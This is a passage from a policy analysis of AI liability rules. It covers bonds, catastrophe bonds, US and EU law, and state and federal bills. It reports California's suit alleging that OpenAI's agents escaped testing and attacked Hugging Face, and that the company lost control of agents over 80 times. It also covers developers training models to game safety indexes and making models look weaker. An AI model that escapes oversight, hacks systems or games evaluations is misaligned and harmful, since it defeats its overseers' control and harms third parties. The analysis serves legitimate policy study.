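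Total production fell much less than the number of companies. Output at the smallest 80% of operators dropped about 5% when they became subject to the rule, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. That year, 12.8% of the high-quality leases held by the smallest 60% of operators changed operator, compared with 3.9% in adjacent years. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower thinks its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

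The environmental improvements were large:

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among operators leaving the industry | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

Departing operators left about 16 orphan wells per month before the requirement and about three per month afterwards. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from an orphan well at $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater.

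The fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51%, when he used Louisiana for comparison. Texas had also begun requiring bonds for long-inactive wells in November 2000, so the 2001 law may not explain all of the changes in violations and blowouts. Violations fell partly because the small companies with the worst records left, not only because operators became more careful. Their exit is still a benefit, and Shavell's model predicts it.

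### What carries over to AI

The Texas study supports the prediction that companies behave differently when bankruptcy no longer protects them. It also suggests that a bond requirement can push many companies out of the market without reducing output much. This second result is less likely to apply to frontier AI, because Texas had thousands of operators, and a company that took over a well could keep pumping the same oil. If a bond requirement excluded one of a handful of AI developers, its rivals might not replace its models or its safety research.

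AI bonds would also have to be much larger relative to the cost of care. An operator that abandons a well without plugging it is almost certain to lose its bond, so a bond slightly larger than the cost of plugging is enough to make it do so, even if the possible damage is far greater. A developer that skips the comprehensive programme raises its chance of losing the bond by only 0.4 percentage points, so the bond has to be 250 times what the developer would save by skipping it. Bonds would work better for duties where it is clear whether the developer has complied, such as keeping usage logs for a stated period or paying for an investigation after an incident.

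Large oil companies also have many wells, and an accident at one seldom means an accident at the others. Boomhower points out that income from the safe wells can then pay for the damage. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so a developer with a hundred million users lacks this protection. Sureties could use drilling records to price a bond for a well, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

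Texas also had the advantage of a law that puts the state's claim for environmental costs ahead of secured lenders' claims. Without such a rule, a company can sometimes escape liability by borrowing against everything it owns, because secured lenders are paid before accident victims. An asset requirement for AI developers would need a similar rule, or would have to count only a developer's assets minus its secured debts.

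The gains in Texas have not lasted. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the bonds no longer cover the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the state's bill at a record $202 million. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover average plugging costs in 11 of 13 states. A fixed sum for AI developers could become too low much faster, since each new model might be able to do more damage than the last.

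Companies have also kept transferring wells to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue companies, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. A developer might likewise sell an old model to a small company that could not pay for accidents the model caused. The law could prevent this by making the buyer meet the same requirement before the transfer.

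Governments can help small companies post bonds, but this may weaken their incentive to take care. In 2024, federal regulators raised one bond requirement from $25,000 to $500,000. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) reports that Wyoming responded with a state-backed pool for small oil and gas producers. A similar pool could let smaller AI developers compete, but unless it charged riskier members more, it would have the same weakness as the state funds for leaking fuel tanks.

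### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier AI. Investors would place money in a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors an annual return, and if a specified AI disaster occurred, some or all of their money would pay for the damage. The article suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

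The contract would have to define the event that releases the money, known as the trigger. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to real harm. The trigger could also be based on total AI losses across the industry. This would avoid disputes over whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability.

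The trigger also determines how much the liability rule matters. If payment depends on a court award, the coupon covers residual harm only under strict liability, as an insurance premium does. If a measurable event is enough to trigger payment, investors lose their money whether or not the developer was careful. The coupon then covers part of the residual harm even under negligence, which discourages deployment much as strict liability does.

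#### How much the coupon could change

The coupon would have a fixed part and a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. AI Frontiers assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a coupon of 10% to 14%, because the risk is new and hard to estimate. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could raise $350 million to $500 million in total. The article suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

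The next table applies this to the strictly liable developer with $5 billion and shows its expected total cost in millions of dollars. It treats the risks in the running example as annual and assumes the index measures them correctly, so the coupon is always six times the investors' expected loss. The bond pays out only after the catastrophe, when the developer also loses its own assets.

| Safety programme | No bond | $100 million bond | $1 billion bond | $6 billion bond |
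|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 112 | 220 | 820 |
| Basic | 60 | 66 | 120 | 420 |
| Advanced | 75 | 78 | 105 | 255 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 206 | 211 | 241 |
| **Cheapest choice** | Basic | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |

A $100 million bond, roughly one developer's share of the initial market, would not change the developer's choice of safety programme. A $1 billion bond, its share of a $5 billion market, would lead it to choose the advanced programme and halve the expected harm. The same amount of fairly priced insurance would achieve less, because investors in the bond charge six times the expected loss, so each reduction in risk saves the developer six times as much as it would under that insurance. Getting the developer to choose the comprehensive programme would still take a bond larger than the whole market that AI Frontiers projects.

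#### Improving the index instead of safety

These results depend on an accurate index. According to AI Frontiers, the index could draw on outside audits and the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute. But a developer would gain from anything that improved its rating, even if it didn't make the model safer.

Suppose the developer has a $1 billion bond and the basic programme. For $5 million, it could write better safety documents and train the model to do well on the tests that count towards the index. If this earned it the same rating as a developer with the advanced programme, its coupon would fall by $30 million. Its total cost would then be $95 million, compared with $105 million if it adopted the advanced programme. Expected harm would stay at $2 billion instead of falling to $1 billion, and investors would be charging half the coupon they should.

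Raters could make this harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and inspecting the company without notice. Investors would have a reason to pay for such checks, since a misleading index puts their money at risk. But many would hold only a small share of the bond and might leave others to pay.

Some investors might be able to ignore the index. An AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall, so AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. An investor whose bet would cover the loss on the bond has little reason to care whether the developer is safe.

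AI Frontiers also expects the bonds to make extinction-level disasters less likely. The bonds could do so only if precautions against smaller disasters also reduced the risk of extinction-level ones, because investors can never lose more than the value of the bond.

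## What existing law and proposed statutes would lead developers to do

Frontier developers in the United States and the European Union mainly face negligence and product liability. These rules encourage care and testing but do little to limit deployment, and neither requires developers to hold insurance or assets. Some proposed statutes would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, while others would protect them from lawsuits if they met certain conditions.

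### American law in December 2026

Negligence liability mostly affects how much care developers take, and Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether it also affects the decision to release a model. California's AB 316 stops developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously, but they can still argue that they took ordinary care, as the website Humanoid Liability points out. A careful developer in California therefore owes nothing for harm that happens despite that care, and would still deploy the biology assistant from the running example.

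Product liability mostly affects a model's design and warnings. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a federal court let a claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead, ruling that a chatbot app could be a product because the claim concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). The companies settled before trial, so the ruling is weak authority for other courts, and OpenAI still disputes in *Raine* whether a chatbot is a product. Because the question is unsettled, plaintiffs often plead several theories at once. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI, for example, claims negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

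Two bills would settle whether a model is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. In Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create federal claims against both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a plaintiff could win by showing that the developer could reasonably have used a safer design. That would encourage developers to adopt safer designs that rivals already use, but it would do less to stop them from releasing a model that was dangerous under every available design.

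### Why strict liability may not apply to AI already

A court could impose strict liability without a new statute by ruling that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. Many American courts follow the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. Under its current version, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care.

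The second requirement is an obstacle because so many people use AI. A plaintiff could reply that only a few companies train frontier models. But the Restatement treats transmitting electricity as common, even though few companies do it, because the wires reach most homes. A court could reason the same way about a model used in most offices. Shavell's objection that common activities can be just as harmful is a good reason to change the requirement, but a trial judge may not feel free to do so.

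Courts also distinguish carrying on a dangerous activity from selling a product that others use dangerously. A contractor who blasts rock is strictly liable, but the company that made the dynamite usually is not. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable after its product leaked from a railway tank car. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the doctrine applies to activities rather than substances, and that care could have prevented the leak.

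On this reasoning, a developer might be strictly liable for what a model does when the developer's own staff run it, but not for what customers do with it. That would give the developer a reason to leave its riskiest work to customers. If those customers had few assets, shifting that work to them could reduce the level of care as well as move the liability.

The seller problem does not arise in OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. But a plaintiff would have difficulty showing that reasonable care could not have prevented the break-in. Proof that the test environment was badly built would make the case look more like ordinary negligence.

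### California's suit over the July break-in

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. It says OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

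The complaint alleges unfair competition, based partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the safe use of a road. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. This is close to a negligence argument, and it concerns internal testing, which product liability does not cover.

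Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That argument would not be a complete defence to a negligence claim, because a whole industry can be careless. It may be a stronger response to the claim that OpenAI misled people, if rivals described similar safeguards in similar words.

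California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and take away its profits from the risky conduct. An order could make a company more careful even if it could not pay for a catastrophe, and could come before anyone suffers a large loss. But the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, which is the same problem courts face under negligence.

The financial remedies could provide less incentive than damages. Suppose running tests without proper isolation saves a developer $20 million and causes $50 million of expected harm to others. If the state has a 50% chance of catching the developer and taking back the saving, the developer still gains $10 million on average by not isolating the tests. At the same odds, damages for the full harm would cost it $25 million on average, more than the $20 million it saved, so it would isolate them. Civil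 penalties under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. For 80 losses of control, that would be $200,000, though a court that counted each misled customer separately could impose far more.

### Published safety plans as evidence of due care

Two state laws may make it easier for courts to decide what due care requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. The states enforce these laws, and injured people cannot sue under them.

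California's penalty for breaking a published plan is at most $1 million per violation. That would not deter a developer who could save $150 million by promising the comprehensive safety programme but running the advanced one. But a plaintiff suing for negligence could show the plan to a jury. In the $200 billion example, if this raised the chance of proving carelessness from 10% to 20%, the developer would run the comprehensive programme.

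California law also presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A plaintiff could argue that a developer's duty to follow its own plan is such a safety rule. The developer would reply that it wrote the plan, so the legislature never decided that each promise in it was necessary. If courts accepted the plaintiff's argument, developers would have a strong reason to follow their plans, but also to promise less in them.

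Developers could therefore publish vague or modest plans. If they all promised only the advanced programme, a court might treat that as the industry's custom and accept it as due care. But publication also lets plaintiffs compare companies. A developer would find it harder to argue that a precaution was unreasonable if three rivals had promised to take it.

Neither law limits the number of models a developer trains or releases. Their main effects are on care, testing and disclosure.

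### European product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law, and if one is late, people suing a private company there may have to rely on the older national rules.

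The directive lets individuals recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. Companies cannot claim under it. If attackers used a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not recover its lost income.

This limits developers' incentive to prevent catastrophes that mainly hurt businesses. If individuals' covered losses were only 10% of the $200 billion harm, a developer facing no other claims would choose the advanced programme, as in the earlier example of incomplete damages. National negligence law could cover some of the remaining losses.

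Liability under the directive is strict in that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A developer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict that defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer cannot gain it by skipping tests that would have found the defect. But the developer is not liable for some of the harm that remains after it takes precautions, so it has less reason to limit deployment than under pure strict liability.

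The new rules on evidence may matter more to developers. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. These rules make it less profitable to skimp on precautions that outsiders cannot easily check.

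Developers also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates, or from a lack of safety updates, while the product is under their control. This encourages care after release, at least for models that stay on the developer's machines. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of that control, which may reduce its later liability even though flaws become harder to fix.

The cut-off date creates a small incentive to release a model before 9 December. The benefit would not last if the developer kept improving the model, because a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

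In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's negligence had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI therefore still depend on national rules about fault and causation. Neither directive would have required AI developers to carry insurance.

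### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The most detailed proposal for strict liability is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote for state legislatures. It would remove the obstacles in current doctrine by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Because it covers development, it would also apply to accidents during internal testing.

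Strict liability would apply if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Below these thresholds, negligence and product liability would still apply. For catastrophes, the bill would make developers pay even for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented, which would give them a reason to deploy less.

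#### Staying just below $1 billion

The property threshold could distort a careful developer's choice of precautions, because a careful developer owes nothing for damage below it. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would do $1.1 billion of damage. A containment system that reduced the damage to $900 million, below the threshold, would prevent $2 million of expected harm but save the developer $11 million in expected liability. The developer might therefore pay $10 million for a system worth only $2 million to society.

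Counting damage over a year makes it harder to avoid liability by causing many small losses. But it also creates a jump in liability. If a careful developer's model had already caused $950 million of damage that year, an attack causing another $60 million would make the developer liable for the full $1.01 billion. If that attack had a 10% chance of happening, continuing the service would add $101 million to the developer's expected liability but only $6 million to expected harm. The developer might therefore suspend a valuable service until the earlier losses fell outside the 12-month period.

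A developer might also divide risky work among several models to keep the property damage from each one under $1 billion. The bill adds up deaths and injuries across all of a developer's models, but for property damage it refers only to harm from "an AI model". A court could read that clause more broadly.

#### Who counts as a frontier developer

The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The threshold is in brackets, so each legislature can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can work across at least two areas of human thinking and can cause catastrophic harm.

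As written, the computing test applies to the company, not to each model. A developer that has exceeded the threshold once could not avoid strict liability by making its next dangerous model slightly smaller. The Future of Life Institute's own summary instead describes the test as requiring the model itself to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Under that version, any developer could avoid strict liability by training a smaller or more efficient model.

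Even under the bill's wording, a start-up has a reason to stay just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The biology assistant earns $100 million under negligence and loses $100 million under strict liability. If the assistant could cause a catastrophe, a start-up could save that $200 million difference by cutting its training run from 1.01 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations, with almost no change in danger. Using the capability test alone would remove this incentive, but companies would be less certain whether the law covered them.

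The definition also includes a parent company with day-to-day authority over a subsidiary's training, evaluation or release decisions. This would stop a parent from avoiding liability by putting a risky model in a thinly funded subsidiary that it continues to run. Passive investors are exempt, so a parent could still avoid liability by giving up that authority, but then the company with the most money to lose would have no say in safety decisions.

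#### Published weights and business customers

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version during the next five years. This would discourage open release, but the developer would not be strictly liable for harm after that period. In the earlier example, the coding agent causes $200 million of expected harm if its weights stay private and $500 million if they are published. If all of this harm is catastrophic and 60% of the $500 million comes after the fifth year, expected damages would be $200 million either way, and the developer would publish the weights to earn another $50 million.

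The problem would be smaller if defences improved quickly and most attacks came early. Liability also might not stop after five years, because another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from frontier models and has no time limit.

Business customers would not be liable under the bill, though they could still be liable under other laws. Contracts that required them to cover a developer's liability would be void, but the developer could still charge higher fees to reflect the risk. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full award from any of them. Those developers could include a company whose model others had used as a base for fine-tuning or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so developers would have more reason to prevent unauthorised copying.

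The bill requires no insurance, bond or minimum assets, despite its finding that no individual victim or business customer could absorb or insure against these harms. The bill would strongly affect a developer worth $1 trillion, but one with $5 billion that could cause the $200 billion catastrophe would still choose the basic safety programme and make all five deployments. The bill's civil penalties would not solve this problem, because they are imposed after the harm and come out of the same assets as damages.

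### Proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and clarify developers' liability for agents, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. If the act made carelessness easier to prove, it would mainly lead developers to take more care and test more. It would limit deployment only if it also made careful developers pay for the harm they still cause.

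A rule for agents would not have a numerical threshold, but developers might still avoid it if it applied only to those who supplied the complete agent. A developer might sell the underlying model and leave customers to add the tools that let it act. Making lawsuits easier would not ensure that developers could pay damages unless Congress also required them to carry insurance or hold enough assets.

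Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making both developers and operators criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Current federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to show when no employee chose the target. If managers risked prison, criminal liability could lead them to take more care even at a company with few assets. But if the offence did not require recklessness or some other fault, managers might cancel useful security tests to protect themselves.

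A group of senators has also discussed a federal duty of care that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and developers could challenge such a decision in federal court. The senators had not published the text of their proposal by mid-September.

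The duty would affect care much as negligence does, while the power to block releases would affect deployment directly. Officials could stop a model that was too dangerous even with every available precaution, whether or not the developer could pay damages. But they would have to estimate the model's benefits and risks before release, when they would know less than a court does after an accident.

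A capability threshold also gives developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, or to avoid finding out how capable it is. Outside testing could reduce this problem. Senator Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing, and who should run the tests is one of the main disputes in the negotiations.

### Protection from lawsuits

Other proposals would give developers a safe harbour, which protects them from some claims if they meet stated conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill, would limit a developer's liability for harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The Future of Life Institute uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. OpenAI supported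 the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The table compares what a solvent developer would owe, in millions of dollars, for property damage just below and just above the threshold. It assumes the careless developer was not reckless and had published the required reports.

| Rule | Careful, 900 of damage | Careful, 1,100 of damage | Careless, 900 of damage | Careless, 1,100 of damage |
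|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Future of Life Institute bill | 0 | 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Illinois bill | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Under the Illinois bill, a careless developer would be better off if an accident did more damage. It would have no financial reason to install even a free system that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million. Suppose courts in the running example considered anything less than the basic programme reckless. A solvent developer would then use that programme and make all five deployments, at an expected net loss to society of $7.7 billion. Strict liability produces the same result for a developer with only $5 billion.

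Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, proposed a narrower kind of protection in 2025. Developers could choose to have private organisations, licensed by the government, certify their safety practices. Certified developers would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models, but would still face claims for accidents in which the model did something nobody intended.

This would reduce the over-refusal that concerns Ramakrishnan. Because a certified developer would not have to pay for misuse, it would let the model answer in the earlier coding example, which is the right decision. But it would do the same if the expected harm of each answer rose from $2 to $5, more than the answer is worth to users, unless the certifier's rules prevented it. The certifier would therefore decide, instead of the courts, how much care developers should take.

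That might work better if the certifier had more technical knowledge than a jury and could update its rules quickly. But developers might choose the least demanding certifier. The government could withdraw that certifier's licence, but only after noticing the problem. Ball's proposal has no damage threshold for developers to stay below, but it would give them a reason to describe an accident as misuse.

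Protection from liability can also make developers more willing to share information. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" offered in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would address the worry that plaintiffs will use test results in court. A more limited rule could protect a developer from punitive damages based on results it had promptly disclosed, while leaving it liable for the harm. That would preserve more of the developer's incentive to fix what it found than immunity would.

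MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills offer safe harbours to companies that follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These would make it clearer to companies how to avoid liability, but a framework for assessing and documenting risks does not necessarily specify how much risk is acceptable. A developer could follow every step and still go no further than the advanced programme.

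### Whether liability should replace regulation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. In October, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

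The best economic argument for relying on liability rather than regulation is that developers know more about their models than officials do. If developers have to pay for harm, they can use that knowledge to choose precautions. Shavell made this general case in 1984, but he also gave two reasons to prefer regulation, both of which apply to the worst AI risks: companies may be unable to pay, and victims may never sue.

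The argument from knowledge also favors strict liability over negligence, the main rule in existing law, because courts judging negligence need much of the same information as regulators. Eastland reports that legal experts see few precedents on how careful AI companies must be or who pays when an agent causes harm. Relying on existing law would therefore leave developers with an uncertain standard of care and little reason to limit deployment.

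Others want liability to support regulation. The Institute for Law & AI argued that the rules in SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, were reasonable but that developers also needed to be strictly liable for harm from inherently dangerous systems. The two policies can correct each other's weaknesses. If a regulator required at least the advanced programme, the developer with $5 billion would move up from the basic programme, halving its expected harm per deployment. A solvent developer under strict liability would exceed the requirement by choosing the comprehensive programme.

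This depends on whether following the regulations protects a company from liability. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. If Congress made it a complete defence, the solvent developer would also stop at the advanced programme, and its expected harm would rise fivefold. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the comprehensive programme, but it would need to know the right level of care for every developer.

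The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The act would override state laws on AI development but keep common-law claims such as negligence, as Hujber notes. The Senate duty-of-care draft would also override state AI laws. If its final text covered strict liability statutes, a state that had passed the Future of Life Institute's bill could lose the only part of its law that made even careful developers pay for catastrophes.

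Lawsuits can also serve as a temporary measure. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that, with federal legislation moving slowly, suing under existing laws is one of the main ways to get redress soon. Some developers might prefer that new liability wait until regulators have set clear standards, which would reduce the risk of overspending on precautions that courts turn out not to require. But developers would meanwhile have less reason to invent better precautions, and regulators would have fewer cases to learn from when setting those standards.
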